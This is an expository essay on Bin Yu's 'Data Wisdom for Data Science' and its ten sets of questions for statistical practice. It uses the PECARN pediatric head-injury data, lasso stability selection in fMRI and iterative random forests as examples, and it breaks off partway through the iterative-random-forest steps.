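# Bin Yu's essay "Data Wisdom for Data Science" and its ten sets of questions

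## The essay and what it means by data wisdom

*Data Wisdom for Data Science* (2015) is a short essay by the statistician Bin Yu about the judgment that good data analysis requires. Data science, as Yu uses the term, always starts from a question in another field, such as neuroscience or banking. Yu is a professor of statistics and of computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, and was president of the Institute of Mathematical Statistics (IMS) in 2014. Her research group works with scientists from other fields on problems such as how the brain's visual cortex processes images and how to detect clouds in satellite pictures of the Arctic.

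Yu wrote the essay at the invitation of ODBMS.org, a web portal on big data and data management, which published it in April 2015. A month later, the website Capital of Statistics published a Chinese translation by Zhang Xinyu and Lü Xiang. The magazine 数学文化 (*Mathematical Culture*) reprinted that translation in 2016 under the title *数据科学中的“数据智慧”*, and the *IMS Bulletin* reprinted the English text in its September 2016 issue. Wang (2021) built a slide presentation around the essay and a set of ten rules for statistical practice.

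### The argument and the definition

Yu begins by observing that much of the research in universities and development in companies focused on large-scale data storage, communication and computation. She accepts that work but argues that data of any size become knowledge only if people value "data wisdom" just as much.

Her reason is that the amount of data has to be adequate for the complexity of the problem. Suppose a bank has records on a million customers and wants to know which of them would buy a new service. If the answer depends on two yes-or-no traits, there are four combinations, with an average of 250,000 customers to learn from in each. If it depends on the exact combination of 20 such traits, there are 1,048,576 combinations, with an average of less than one customer in each, which is too few to learn from.

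Yu doesn't explain how she gets from there to judgment, but the reasoning is easy to infer. However much data the bank can store, somebody has to decide which traits could plausibly matter and how simple a description will do before the bank can tell which kind of problem it has. Those decisions take knowledge of banking as well as statistics.

Yu adapted her definition of data wisdom from the first sentence of Wikipedia's entry on wisdom. She defines it as "the ability to combine domain, mathematical, and methodological knowledge" with good judgment, common sense, insight, understanding and experience, and to use all of these to examine data critically and reach decisions.

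Domain knowledge is knowledge of the field the question comes from, and a domain expert is someone who has it, such as a doctor or a neuroscientist. Mathematical knowledge lets an analyst work out what follows from a set of assumptions. Methodological knowledge is knowing how techniques behave and when they fail. An analyst with all of this knowledge still needs common sense, for example to notice that a clerk typed 999 for "unknown" in a column of ages before averaging it. Yu calls data wisdom a mix of mathematical, scientific and humanistic abilities, part science and part art. It is an ability that people have or lack, and she offers no test for telling who has it.

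### What Yu owes to Tukey and Box

Little of this was new in 2015. Yu admits that the term "data wisdom" is "a re-branding" of what is essential in the best applied statistics she knows, and that John W. Tukey and George Box had described those elements more eloquently. She links to one paper by each.

The larger debt is to Tukey's *The Future of Data Analysis* (1962). Re-reading the 67-page paper, Hand (2023) points out that it was written well before R or Python existed. Tukey had long thought of himself as a statistician, but watching mathematical statistics develop had made him doubt it. He decided that his real interest was "data analysis", by which he meant planning data collection and interpreting results as well as the formal procedures.

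Tukey thought almost every analysis draws on judgment from at least three sources. An analyst needs experience of the field the data come from, broad experience of how particular techniques have worked in many fields, and abstract results about those techniques, from either proofs or simulated samples. Yu's domain, methodological and mathematical knowledge match these three sources in order. Tukey also warned that replacing judgment with knowledge helps only if people use that knowledge with judgment, which is very nearly how Yu defines data wisdom.

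Other parts of the essay have counterparts in Tukey's paper. Yu puts the question first, and Tukey's most important maxim was "Far better an approximate answer to the right question" than an exact answer to the wrong one. He also thought it unrealistic to plan on a single analysis, because the results of one so often make another necessary. In new areas, he wanted analysts to ask first what the data suggest and only later what they establish. Yu gives nearly the same advice when she tells analysts to look for a question in one part of the data and for its answer in another.

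Tukey and Yu were responding to different distractions. In 1962, Tukey was arguing with colleagues who equated statistics with finding the optimal procedure. He thought they held this view because they didn't want data analysis to look like a matter of judgment. Yu, in 2015, was writing for people excited about scale.

Yu explicitly takes one idea from Box's "Science and Statistics" (1976), that statistical investigation is iterative. Box described science as a back-and-forth between theory and practice, in which an analyst proposes a model, finds out where it fails and revises it. This is why Yu allows people to take her questions out of order once an analysis is under way. In their textbook *Veridical Data Science* (2024), Yu and Barter credit the same paper, along with a 1981 book by Cox and Snell, for the view of data science as a process with many stages.

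### Does the new name add anything?

Yu accepts that data wisdom is good applied statistics under a new name. She defends the name because it conveys these skills to people outside the community better than "applied statistics" does, at least "to a first approximation", and because an informative name is a step towards getting them recognised within data science.

The essay appeared on a data-management portal, which supports Yu's choice of name. Readers there might well take "applied statistics" to mean running standard tests, while "wisdom" at least suggests judgment. Statisticians also had a professional interest in the name, because helping outsiders see the statistics in data science helps statisticians claim a place in the field. Yu had made that claim a year earlier in the title of her IMS presidential address, *Let us own data science* (2014).

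Tukey had renamed the field before Yu, but to give its practitioners more freedom. In *Data analysis, computation and mathematics*, Tukey (1972) wrote that the name "data analysis" in place of "statistics" "allows us to use probability where it is needed" and to avoid it where it isn't. Yu's new name is meant to inform outsiders, so her defence of it depends on whether they do understand the field better, and she gives no evidence that they do.

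"Data wisdom" works well enough as a label for a definition and a list of questions, but it is unproven as publicity for applied statistics, and the little evidence there is doesn't favour Yu. The Chinese translators turned "re-branding" into 重新定义, "redefinition", and dropped the words "I admit". They also blurred her reason for the new name, saying that it sums up the field better than "applied statistics" and that it would be good if people outside statistics knew this too. Yu later put another name, "veridical", on the cover of her textbook. The word means "truthful", and she and Barter have to explain it in their preface, so it seems unlikely that they chose it to inform people new to the field.

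### Learning it from people and from books

Yu holds that people learn data wisdom best by working with someone who has it. In the 2015 text she adds that it is very hard to learn "by reading a book" without guidance from experienced practitioners. The IMS reprint has "just by reading a book", and the Chinese translators also wrote "only". The extra word clarifies that Yu is objecting to learning from a book alone, which the condition about guidance already implied.

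Tukey had made much the same observation. He wrote that every science must teach its apprentices to think in its own way, and that physicists learn this through long contact with masters of their field. Data analysts had far less of that contact. Their teachers tended to treat statistics as part of mathematics, their courses gave little attention to data analysis, and doctoral students spent fewer years working closely with professionals. Because he expected this to change slowly, Tukey asked experienced analysts to publish their opinions, even at the risk of being wrong, and to show how they used judgment. Yu's ten sets of questions are a similar substitute for long contact with experts, meant to "help form or cultivate" data wisdom.

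Yu and Rebecca Barter published the textbook nine years later, and it is also free online. In the abstract of a talk about it for the National Institute of Statistical Sciences (NISS), Yu explained that they wrote it because data science education lags well behind the demand for it. The book has chapters on cleaning data, exploring them and making predictions, all within Yu's framework of predictability, computability and stability (PCS). Yu and Barter refer readers elsewhere for programming lessons and most of the mathematical theory.

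Yu and Barter's book on this subject leaves room for a teacher, so it is less at odds with the essay than it may seem. They encourage instructors to replace the case studies with examples from their own research, where they have the domain knowledge. Some exercises are open-ended projects in which students analyse a new dataset in their own way.

Ruobin Gong, a statistician at Rutgers University, and her colleague Matteo Bonvini added the book to a master's course on regression and time series, as a guide to a written project that ended in a prediction contest. Gong calls it a great success and says students wrote to say how much they valued working on an open-ended problem with real data. This is encouraging, but it is a teacher's account, with no comparison class and no measure of whether the students' judgment improved. The students also had two instructors and a project to go with the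 book, so their experience isn't evidence against Yu's doubts about reading alone.

Gong, Bonvini and Yu discussed such courses in August 2025 at the Joint Statistical Meetings in Nashville, in a session called *Veridical Data Science Education* (2025). Andrew Bray, who had adapted the approach for an introductory undergraduate course at Berkeley, and Joshua Rosenberg, who studies data science education, were also there. An interview that grew out of the session, *Data Science in the Classroom* (Gong, 2026), appeared in the *Journal of Statistics and Data Science Education* in April 2026. It covers topics from the panelists' own routes into the field to the challenges that large language models bring to these classes. Yu said on the panel that she aimed to teach "a way of doing data science, which is holistic", as quoted by CITRIS, a University of California research center. Her students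 would learn current methods and work on practical projects set in domain knowledge, so they would still be learning by doing with guidance from someone experienced.

So the book and the panel are consistent with the essay's claim but don't test it. A test would compare people who learned beside a good analyst with people who only did the reading, and neither Yu nor Tukey cites such a comparison. Yu bases both the claim and her closing advice on experience. She writes that the answers to her questions lie outside statistics, with the "dead" (papers, reports, books) and the "living" (people), and that it is usually a knowledgeable person who can point to the right paper.

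### The ten sets, and some terms

Yu's ten sets of questions are these:

1. Question: what does someone in the field want to know?
2. Collection: which data would be best, and how did people gather the actual ones?
3. Meaning: what does each number measure?
4. Relevance: can these data answer the question?
5. Translation: how does the question become a statistical one?
6. Comparability: are the units alike enough to pool?
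7. Visualization: what do plots and summaries reveal?
8. Randomness: where does chance enter, and what justifies modelling it that way?
9. Stability: does the conclusion survive reasonable changes?
10. Validation: how would anyone know that the analysis is good?

Yu calls the list of questions "not meant to be exhaustive". The order is natural at the start of a project, but analysts need not follow it afterwards.

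Exploratory data analysis, a term Yu credits to Tukey, means looking through data for patterns and questions before settling on a precise question. Suppose an analyst explores 100 traits in the bank's customer records, none of them related to who buys the service. The analyst flags any trait that differs between buyers and non-buyers by an amount that chance alone would reach only 5% of the time. About five traits will still be flagged. Believing that those five are related to buying would be overfitting, which means mistaking noise in one dataset for a pattern that will hold in others.

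Analysts usually guard against false leads by holding out data. They set some customers aside while forming a question or a model, and use those customers' data only to check it. Each false lead then has a 5% chance of passing this check, so an average of 0.25 false leads get through.

Customers are exchangeable if their order and labels carry no information, so an analyst can shuffle them or draw subsamples freely. Mathematically, reordering them leaves their joint probability distribution unchanged. They are not exchangeable if some share a household and tend to buy together, because then it matters who lives with whom.

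A perturbation is a reasonable change to the data, the method or an earlier choice that an analyst makes to see whether the conclusion still holds. Examples include dropping a random tenth of the customers from the data and trying a different model. A conclusion is stable if it holds under appropriate perturbations.

Two more terms come from Yu's later work and don't appear in the essay. A judgment call is a choice on which competent people could reasonably differ, such as whether to drop customers with no recorded income or estimate their income. The data science life cycle covers an analysis from the question through collection, cleaning, exploration and modelling to reporting. Yu and Barter warn that hardly any real project goes through these stages in order.

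## The questions about the problem and the data

Yu's first seven sets of questions take an analyst from a question in another field to data that are nearly ready for modelling. The essay illustrates them only briefly, so this section uses a running example. When a child arrives at an emergency department after a blow to the head, a doctor has to decide whether to order a CT scan, which can reveal bleeding in the brain but exposes the child to radiation. The Pediatric Emergency Care Applied Research Network (PECARN) collected data on about 43,000 such children to find out which children can safely skip the scan. Rewolinski and Yu (2025) use these data in *PCS Workflow for Veridical Data Science in the Age of AI*, but the essay does not.

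### 1. Question

Because the question comes from outside statistics, Yu tells analysts to begin by talking to domain experts, who know the earlier work and may want to reformulate the question. The experts are also busy, so she counts interpersonal skills as part of the job. An analyst who skips this step may answer the wrong question. For example, an analyst working alone might try to predict which scans will show any injury, but doctors mainly worry about dangerous injuries. In *Identification of children at very low risk of clinically-important brain injuries*, Kuppermann, Holmes and colleagues (2009) counted an injury as important only if it led to death, neurosurgery, more than 24 hours on a breathing tube, or at least two nights in hospital.

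Often the data exist before anyone has a precise question, and the analyst has to search them for one. Yu warns against then using the same data to confirm whatever turns up. If the bank's 100 irrelevant traits are independent and each is tested at the 5% level, the chance of correctly ruling out all of them is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%, so there is a 99.4% chance that at least one appears relevant. Testing that trait again on the same customers doesn't help, because the fluke that made it stand out is still in the data. On held-out customers, it passes only 5% of the time.

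This protection weakens if the analyst retests every trait that passed the first test, because the chance that at least one of the 100 passes both tests is about 22%. In *An Introduction to Prediction Problems*, a chapter of their textbook, Yu and Barter explain that held-out data an analyst has used to choose between models can't fairly measure how well the chosen model will do, so they keep a third set of data untouched for that. Kuppermann and colleagues developed their rules on 33,785 children and checked them on 8,627 others.

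Yu adds that a split must respect "the underlying structures" in the data, such as clustering. Suppose ten patients have 100 brain scans each, and an analyst randomly divides the 1,000 scans into two halves. Each half will contain about 50 scans of every patient. A model that only matches scans from the same person will then get nearly every diagnosis in the second half right, even if it has learned nothing about the disease. Putting five patients in each half prevents this. It also makes clear how limited the evidence is, because the model is tested on five people rather than 500 independent scans.

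Yagis, Atnafu and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of data leakage in brain MRI classification*, measured how misleading this can be. They took brain scans of 200 people, labelled each person at random as healthy or as having Alzheimer's disease, and trained three neural networks on slices of the scans. Because the labels were random, nothing in the images could predict them. The networks still reached 94% to 96% accuracy when slices from the same person were in both the training and test sets, but only about 50%, the same as guessing, when each person's slices were kept in one set.

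Researchers may often make this mistake. *Deep Learning for the Assessment of Alveolar Bone Loss on Intraoral Radiographs*, a 2026 review of work on dental X-rays, covers 16 publications, only four of which confirmed that the data were split by patient.

The right way to split the head-injury data into training and test sets depends on where doctors will use the resulting rule. If the rule is meant for new hospitals, the best test would hold out all the patients from some hospitals. Outside analysts can't do this, or test the rule on later patients, because PECARN's *Documentation and Data Dictionary for the Public Use Dataset* (2012) lists no column for the hospital or the date of the visit.

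### 2. Collection

Yu wants analysts to work out which data would be ideal even if they already have a dataset, because comparing the two can expose shortcomings. She recommends ideas from experimental design and active learning, a branch of machine learning in which an algorithm selects the cases most worth labelling next.

Scanning every child would be ideal but unethical. Doctors scanned only 35% of the children that Kuppermann and colleagues analysed, so an injury in one of the others could have gone unnoticed. For children who had gone home, PECARN therefore had staff phone the guardians 7 to 90 days after the visit. If they couldn't reach a guardian, they checked medical records and county morgue records. This works only because the study concerned injuries with serious consequences. A phone call wouldn't reveal a small bleed that healed by itself.

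Yu's other questions here are about who collected the data, where, when, with what instruments, and whether any of this changed along the way. She suggests that analysts imagine themselves at the site. Here, that is one of 25 emergency departments between June 2004 and September 2006, where a doctor, nurse practitioner or physician assistant is filling in a standard form before knowing any scan result. Someone who had just seen a bleed on a scan might have remembered the child as sleepier than the child was, which would make sleepiness look like a better warning sign than it is. It is also easy to imagine staff leaving boxes blank, and Rewolinski and Yu think human error under pressure probably explains many of the gaps in the data.

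### 3. Meaning

The third set is about what a number means, whether it measures what it is supposed to, and how things could go wrong. Many of the numbers in the PECARN data are codes. For vomiting episodes, 1 means once, 2 means twice, 3 means more than twice, and 92 means "not applicable". An analyst who averages that column without checking the codes will count children who never vomited as having vomited 92 times.

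Rewolinski and Yu find the code useful for telling intentional gaps from accidental ones, but it is less reliable for this than they suggest, because PECARN also used 92 when the answer to the preceding question was missing. So a 92 for vomiting episodes can mean that the child didn't vomit, or that nobody recorded whether the child did. For headache severity, it can also mean that the child was too young to say. To tell these apart, the analyst has to check the answer to the preceding question.

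The Glasgow Coma Scale measures alertness by adding scores for eye opening (1 to 4), speech (1 to 5) and movement (1 to 6), so a fully alert child scores 15. In some records, the total doesn't equal the sum of its parts. If a form has 4, 4 and 6 but a total of 15, either the total is wrong and the child was slightly confused, or the speech score is wrong and the child was fully alert. The difference matters because PECARN counts any score below 15 as altered mental status, which excludes a child from the group that can skip the scan.

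Yu also asks what statistical assumptions an analyst makes by supposing that nothing went wrong. An analyst who drops every child whose scores don't add up, for example, assumes that such errors are unrelated to how badly the child was hurt. That could easily be false, since staff may make more mistakes when a child is badly hurt.

### 4. Relevance

Accurate data may still not answer the question, so Yu asks whether the data can answer it "in whole or in part" and what else to collect if they can't. The PECARN data show how often children with particular signs turned out to have an important injury, which is only part of what is needed to decide who can safely skip a scan. They can't show how much harm the scans did, because a cancer caused by radiation would appear long after the last follow-up phone call. Rewolinski and Yu take the cancer risk from another study, which estimated that one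 in every 313 head CT scans of children leads to cancer.

The answer also applies only to some children. Kuppermann and colleagues made their rules for children with coma scores of 14 or 15 who arrived within 24 hours of the injury. The public dataset also includes children with lower scores, and for many of them the decision is easy. *Pediatric Head Injury*, an article for clinicians, recommends a scan for any child scoring below 13. Including these easy cases would make a model look better. PECARN also left out children with bleeding disorders, so a doctor can't use these data to decide whether a child with haemophilia can go without a scan.

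### 5. Translation

Analysts can usually turn a practical question into a statistical one in more than one way. Yu wants them to list the pros and cons of each before choosing a model, and she gives prediction and inference as examples. A prediction question is about the unknown outcome of a particular case, such as whether this child has an important injury. An inference question is about an unknown quantity in a population, such as by how much vomiting raises the risk of such an injury among otherwise similar children.

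Analysts can check predictions against the outcomes of children whose data they held out, but they have no record of the true effect of vomiting to check an estimate against. Rewolinski and Yu point out that inference typically relies on assumptions about probability distributions that may be impossible to check.

The choice between inference and prediction can change the answer. *Pediatric Head Injury* cites a review in which 0.2% of children with vomiting alone had an important injury, compared with 2.5% of those who also had other findings. For inference, this suggests that vomiting by itself is a weak sign. But it is useful for prediction if asking about it catches injured children whom the other signs would miss. Kuppermann and colleagues kept vomiting in their rule for older children, so an older child who vomits doesn't count as very low risk, even with no other signs.

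Even two prediction tasks can lead to different conclusions. In one analysis, Rewolinski and Yu recommended a scan whenever the predicted risk of an important injury was above 1 in 313 (about 0.32%), the estimated risk of cancer from the scan. A child with a 0.2% risk of such an injury would therefore not be scanned. Using this threshold assumes that a missed brain injury and a later cancer are equally bad, which many doctors and parents would dispute.

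Doctors deciding whether to scan a particular child need a prediction, and someone has to decide which errors matter most. Only 376 of the 42,412 children, or 0.9%, had an important injury, so a rule that no child needs a scan would be right 99.1% of the time while missing every injured child. A needless scan carries a small risk, but a missed injury can kill, so the researchers cared most about the share of injured children that a rule would miss. In the group that Kuppermann and colleagues held out, the rule for children under two missed none of the 25 injured children, and the rule for older children missed two of 63, neither of whom needed neurosurgery. The result for children under two is uncertain, because the 95% confidence interval for the share of injured children that the rule catches goes down to 86%.

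A prediction model can use only what a doctor knows at the time of the decision. The dataset also includes scan findings and whether the child stayed in hospital for two nights, which doctors learn only later. A model that used those columns would appear very accurate but be useless in an emergency department. Yu and Barter give a similar example, predicting a house's price from the tax paid on its sale. They also warn that a good predictor isn't necessarily a cause. A parent's feeling that a child isn't acting normally helps to predict an injury but doesn't cause it.

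### 6. Comparability

Yu's sixth set of questions guards against combining data that aren't comparable. Age is the obvious difficulty with the head-injury data. A speech score of 5 means "oriented" for a child who can talk and "coos/babbles" for a baby, and a baby can't report a headache. Radiation is also more dangerous for the youngest children. *Pediatric Head Injury* puts the risk of a fatal cancer from one head scan at up to 1 in 1,500 for a one-year-old and 1 in 5,000 for a ten-year-old.

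Kuppermann and colleagues made a separate rule for children under two. A child is at very low risk only if everything in the column for their age is true:

| | Under two | Two and older |
|---|---|---|
| Mental status | Normal | Normal |
| Loss of consciousness | None, or less than 5 seconds | None |
| Cause of injury | Not severe | Not severe |
| Skull | No fracture that a doctor can feel | No signs of a fracture at the base of the skull |
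| Other signs | No scalp swelling except at the front; acting normally, according to the parents | No vomiting; no severe headache |

PECARN also defines a severe fall by age, as one of more than three feet for children under two and more than five feet for older children. The two age groups' rules are easy to mix up, and Rewolinski and Yu swap the two skull signs in their description of the rules.

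Two smaller questions in the same set are whether the units are independent and whether two columns duplicate the same variable. Two siblings from the same car crash, for example, wouldn't be independent. The PECARN data contain age in months, age in years, and a column for whether the child is under two. A regression that includes both months and years may split the effect of age between them almost arbitrarily, so that neither seems to matter much.

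### 7. Visualization

Yu tells analysts to plot one or two variables at a time and look for missing values, implausible ranges and anything unexpected. A bar chart of vomiting episodes would have bars at 1, 2 and 3 and another far away at 92. Finding the faulty coma scores takes a plot of two variables, because a total of 15 looks fine by itself. In a plot of recorded totals against the sums of their parts, the mismatches fall off the diagonal.

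Yu argues that plots are so effective because vision takes up 30% of the human cortex. That may explain why people notice patterns easily, but it doesn't make a plot better than a simple check. One line of code would find every coma score whose parts don't add up to the total, so plots are most useful for finding errors nobody thought to check for.

With big data, she finds that plots are often most useful after some modelling, when the analyst can look at the residuals, which are the differences between the observed values and the model's predictions. A single model for all the children might do well on average but underestimate the risk for babies. Plotting the residuals by age would show this, and the analyst would then return to the question of whether the children are comparable.

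### What about data cleaning?

None of the ten sets is about cleaning data. Sets 3, 6 and 7 help an analyst find misleading codes, duplicate columns and impossible values, but Yu doesn't say what to do about them. If a child's total coma score doesn't equal the sum of its parts, the analyst could drop the child from the data, trust the total or recalculate it. These sets don't prompt the analyst to record that choice or try the alternatives.

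This is a serious omission for anyone using the public PECARN data. PECARN most rigorously checked the data for the children and columns it used for the two rules, so the rest of the dataset probably contains more errors. A decade after the essay, Rewolinski and Yu called cleaning perhaps the most underemphasized part of the data science life cycle. They advise alternating between cleaning and plotting, and keeping several cleaned versions of the data. They also compared 19 versions that Yu's students had made from the PECARN records.

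## The questions about randomness, stability and validation

Yu's last three sets of questions are about how far to trust the result of an analysis.

### 8. Randomness

Yu asks what randomness means in the data at hand because p-values and confidence intervals depend on the answer. A p-value, for example, is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there is no real effect. To calculate it, an analyst has to know how the result could have varied by chance. Yu wants analysts to make the source of that variation as explicit as possible and to say what domain knowledge supports it.

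She considers random assignment one of the best examples. Suppose researchers randomly choose four of eight patients to receive a treatment, and those four survive while the other four die. If the treatment did nothing, the same four would have survived anyway, and the researchers happened to choose them. There are 70 ways to choose four patients from eight, so the probability of choosing those four is 1/70, about 1.4%. We can calculate this without a theory of how survival varies between patients, because the researchers introduced the randomness themselves.

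The Neyman–Rubin model, which Yu cites, extends this reasoning to treatments that do have an effect. Patient $i$ has two fixed outcomes, $a_i$ with the treatment and $b_i$ without it, and researchers see only one of them. The average effect is the mean of all the $a_i$ minus the mean of all the $b_i$. Researchers can't observe this directly, but the difference in mean outcome between the treated and untreated groups equals it on average over all possible assignments. The model still assumes that one patient's treatment doesn't affect another's outcome.

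Yu and her colleagues applied this model in *Lasso adjustments of treatment effect estimates in randomized experiments* (Bloniarz, Liu et al., 2015) to PAC-man, a trial of a heart-monitoring catheter in 65 intensive care units in the UK. An earlier observational study had found that the catheter reduced survival, but doctors may have used it on the sickest patients. Random assignment removes that bias, but the groups can still differ by chance. In PAC-man, the patients without a catheter had a slightly higher estimated risk of death at the start, and random assignment would produce a difference that large only about once in 200 trials. A plain comparison could therefore make the catheter look better than it was, so the researchers adjusted for the patients' characteristics.

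Nobody assigned anything at random in the PECARN head-injury data, so the confidence interval for the under-twos' rule, which went down to 86%, depends on assuming that the injured children were independent draws from one large population. Under that assumption, a rule that catches a share q of injured children has a q^25 chance of catching all 25 in the held-out group, which is 2.5% when q is 0.863. The children in the data were whichever injured children came to the study's hospitals while it ran. Treating them as random draws may be reasonable, but judging that requires knowledge of hospitals and head injuries.

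In *Veridical Data Science*, a 2020 paper with the same title as the later textbook, Yu and Karl Kumbier call the distribution in a statistical model a physical construct if someone carried out the randomization. Otherwise it is a mental construct that needs justifying. They complain that analysts seldom justify it yet take the resulting p-values seriously, even values as small as 10^-8. Such values depend heavily on the assumed shape of the distribution's tails, where there are hardly any data. For example, an estimate 5.6 standard errors from zero has a p-value of about 2 in 100 million under a normal distribution. Under a t distribution with ten degrees of freedom, which looks similar but has fatter tails, it is about 2 in 10,000.

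### 9. Stability

Even a well-justified p-value accounts only for the variation in the model of chance, not for the different methods another competent analyst might have chosen. Yu's ninth set of questions covers the choice of method as well. The analyst tries other off-the-shelf methods to see whether they give the same qualitative conclusion, then perturbs the data by adding noise or, if the units are exchangeable, by taking subsamples. Yu advises trusting only the conclusions that hold under these checks. She calls them an "easy-to-implement, first defense" against overfitting and false discoveries, and a form of reproducibility.

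For more on why stability matters, Yu refers readers to her paper *Stability* (2013), based on a lecture she gave in Istanbul in 2012. She stresses there that a conclusion is stable only relative to a particular aim and a particular perturbation. She argues for testing stability by pointing out that researchers who scan someone's brain for two hours could just as well have stopped ten minutes earlier. If their conclusion depends on those ten minutes, it depends on an arbitrary scheduling decision.

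Analysts who apply the test will miss some real effects, because a subsample is smaller than the full dataset. An effect 2.5 standard errors from zero is significant at the 5% level, but in a typical random half of the data it will be only about 1.8 standard errors from zero, which is not significant. Yu accepts that some effects will be missed, and thinks this may even be desirable given how much scientists over-claim.

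### Choosing stable features in brain scans

Yu's main example in *Stability* comes from her work with the Gallant Lab, a neuroscience laboratory at Berkeley. People watched films while functional MRI (fMRI), an indirect measure of brain activity, recorded signals from their visual cortex. The scanner divides the brain into voxels, cubes about a millimetre across, and the researchers wanted to know which features of the film drive each voxel's signal. Each feature was the output of a filter that responds to a pattern with a particular position, orientation and fineness, at one of four time lags.

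There were 8,556 features and only 7,200 observations, so ordinary regression had no unique answer. The lasso, a regression method that keeps few features, gets around this by choosing the coefficients $\beta$ that minimise

$$\|Y - X\beta\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_j |\beta_j|$$

Here $Y$ contains the voxel's signals, $X$ contains the features, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty on large coefficients. A higher $\lambda$ generally makes more coefficients exactly zero.

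Analysts usually choose $\lambda$ by cross-validation. They divide the data into, say, ten blocks, fit the model on nine, predict the tenth, repeat for every block, and keep the $\lambda$ with the smallest prediction error. The resulting models usually predict well, but they tend to be unstable when features are correlated. If two neighbouring filters respond almost identically, the lasso may keep either one. Removing a few minutes of film can change which one it keeps while the predictions hardly change.

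Lim and Yu (2013), in *Estimation Stability with Cross Validation (ESCV)*, proposed a way to choose $\lambda$ that takes stability into account. Cross-validation already produces $V$ fitted models, each from a different subsample. Let $\hat{Y}_v(\lambda)$ be the predictions of model $v$ for the full dataset, and $\bar{Y}(\lambda)$ the average of these predictions over all the models. The estimation-stability measure is then

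$$ES(\lambda) = \frac{\frac{1}{V}\sum_{v=1}^{V}\|\hat{Y}_v(\lambda) - \bar{Y}(\lambda)\|_2^2}{\|\bar{Y}(\lambda)\|_2^2}$$

ES is the spread of the fits divided by the squared size of their average. Suppose there is one observation and two models, which predict 9 and 11. The spread is 1 and the average is 10, so ES is 0.01. If they predict 1 and 3, the spread is still 1 but ES is 0.25, because the disagreement is large relative to the predictions. Without the division, the measure would favour models that predict values near zero, since their predictions barely vary.

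ES can also dip by accident when the data are mostly noise. The selection rule, ES-CV, is therefore limited to penalties at least as high as the one cross-validation chose. Among those, it picks the penalty at the local minimum with the lowest ES. If cross-validation drops every feature because none of them predicts the signal, ES-CV drops them all too.

Yu compared the two rules on 2,088 voxels with clear signals. ES-CV cut the average number of features from 58.8 to 24.3. The average correlation between predicted and observed signals, measured on separate validation data, fell only from 0.506 to 0.499. Smaller models were expected because ES-CV can only raise the penalty, but it is surprising that more than half of the features contributed almost nothing to prediction.

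It is harder to tell whether the remaining features are the right ones. Lim and Yu have some evidence from a similar experiment with photographs, where they plotted the features for four randomly chosen voxels. The features that ES-CV selected were clustered in one part of the image, as neuroscientists would expect, while the extra ones that cross-validation selected were scattered. The models didn't use the positions of the features, so this is a fair check, though a small one.

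Their simulations are less favorable to ES-CV. In one, with 100 observations, only ten of 300 features mattered. With uncorrelated features and moderate noise, ES-CV found 9.0 of the ten on average and kept 17.3 irrelevant ones, while cross-validation found 9.7 and kept 37.2. When every pair of features had a correlation of 0.5, both rules found 9.4, but ES-CV kept 26.1 irrelevant features and cross-validation kept 30.9. ES-CV kept fewer irrelevant features in both cases, but most of the features it kept were still irrelevant.

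ES also measures the stability of the predictions, not of the list of features. Lim and Yu chose this because different combinations of correlated features can fit about equally well, so comparing the coefficients of only ten models gives erratic results. A low ES therefore doesn't guarantee that the same features would be selected in another sample.

### Stability and interpretation

This matters because scientists want to learn from the features as well as predict with them. Suppose one model predicts a voxel's signal from edges at the left of the image, and another predicts it equally well from edges near the centre. A neuroscientist would draw different conclusions from each about what that part of the brain does, and couldn't use accuracy to tell which is right. If a small change in the data can switch the result from one model to the other, neither feature is stable enough to interpret.

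Yu and four colleagues made this a general rule in *Interpretable machine learning* (Murdoch, Singh and colleagues, 2019), six years after *Stability*. They call stability a prerequisite for trustworthy interpretations and write that "one should not interpret parts of a model which are not stable". They apply this to the lasso in particular. Analysts shouldn't interpret a sparse model's coefficients if small perturbations of the data change which features the model keeps.

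The paper's PDR framework has three criteria for an interpretation. Predictive accuracy is how well the model captures the relationships in the data. Descriptive accuracy is how faithfully the interpretation captures what the model has learned. Relevancy is whether the interpretation gives a particular audience insight into the problem they care about.

For example, suppose a neural network predicts brain injuries from the PECARN data, and a software tool reports that the network relies mostly on vomiting. If the network misses many injured children, its predictive accuracy is poor, and knowing how it works reveals little about injuries. If the network actually relies on mental status, the tool's descriptive accuracy is poor. Even if both kinds of accuracy are good, a description averaged over thousands of children may not be relevant to a doctor who wants to know why the network flagged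 this child.

Murdoch and colleagues say that predictive and descriptive accuracy often conflict. A neural network may predict better than a short list of rules but be harder to describe. They say the choice depends on the purpose of the analysis. Someone checking a model for fairness, for instance, may care more about descriptive accuracy.

Relevancy resembles the essay's demand that analysts start from a question in another field, because in both cases people outside statistics decide what counts as useful. For relevancy, those people are the users of the answer rather than the domain experts who help to frame the problem in Yu's first set of questions. Murdoch and colleagues note that a patient, a doctor, a biologist and a statistician may each want a different interpretation of the same model, as long as they are consistent. An analyst could follow the essay's advice on the question and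 still give patients an explanation that only biologists can use.

### Stable but wrong

A stable conclusion can still be false. Suppose a thermometer always reads two degrees too high. The average of any subsample of its readings is also two degrees too high, and so is the average after adding random noise, apart from small fluctuations. Trying other methods or holding out data doesn't help, because all the readings have the same error. Collecting more readings makes the average more stable but not more accurate.

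Misread codes, such as PECARN's 92, have the same effect because they distort every large subsample alike. Lim and Yu give a simpler example, an estimate that is stable but "certainly meaningless" because it is the same constant whatever the data. They call stability necessary but not sufficient for a reasonable estimation procedure.

A broader range of perturbations would catch some of these errors. In *Stability*, Yu counts repeating the experiment as a perturbation, and repeating it with a different thermometer would expose the faulty one. But the essay's ninth set of questions lists only trying other methods, adding noise and taking subsamples, which all reuse the same data.

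### 10. Validation

In her final set of questions, Yu asks how we know that an analysis is good. She suggests choosing a performance metric, comparing the results with other kinds of data or prior knowledge, and collecting new data if necessary. A metric calculated from the faulty thermometer's readings would not reveal its error, but records from a nearby weather station would. Prior knowledge would also reveal it, because a thermometer in melting ice should read 0°C and this one would read 2°C.

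Yu's work on gene regulation shows how these checks work together. In *iterative Random Forests to discover predictive and stable high-order interactions*, Basu, Kumbier and colleagues (2017) studied enhancers in fruit fly embryos. Enhancers are stretches of DNA that help to switch on genes. Proteins called transcription factors bind to them, often in combination, and the researchers wanted to know which combinations matter.

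Their method, iterative random forests (iRF), builds on the random forest, which combines the predictions of hundreds of decision trees. Each tree sorts DNA sequences by a series of splits, such as whether a lot of a certain protein binds there. iRF works in these steps:

1. Grow a random forest, then grow it again several times, each time favouring the features that mattered most in the previous round.
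2. Draw bootstrap samples, which are random samples of the data with replacement, and grow a forest on each using the final weights.
3. In each of these forests, search for combinations of features that often appear on the same path through a tree.
4. Give each combination a stability score, which is the share of bootstrap samples in which the search found it.

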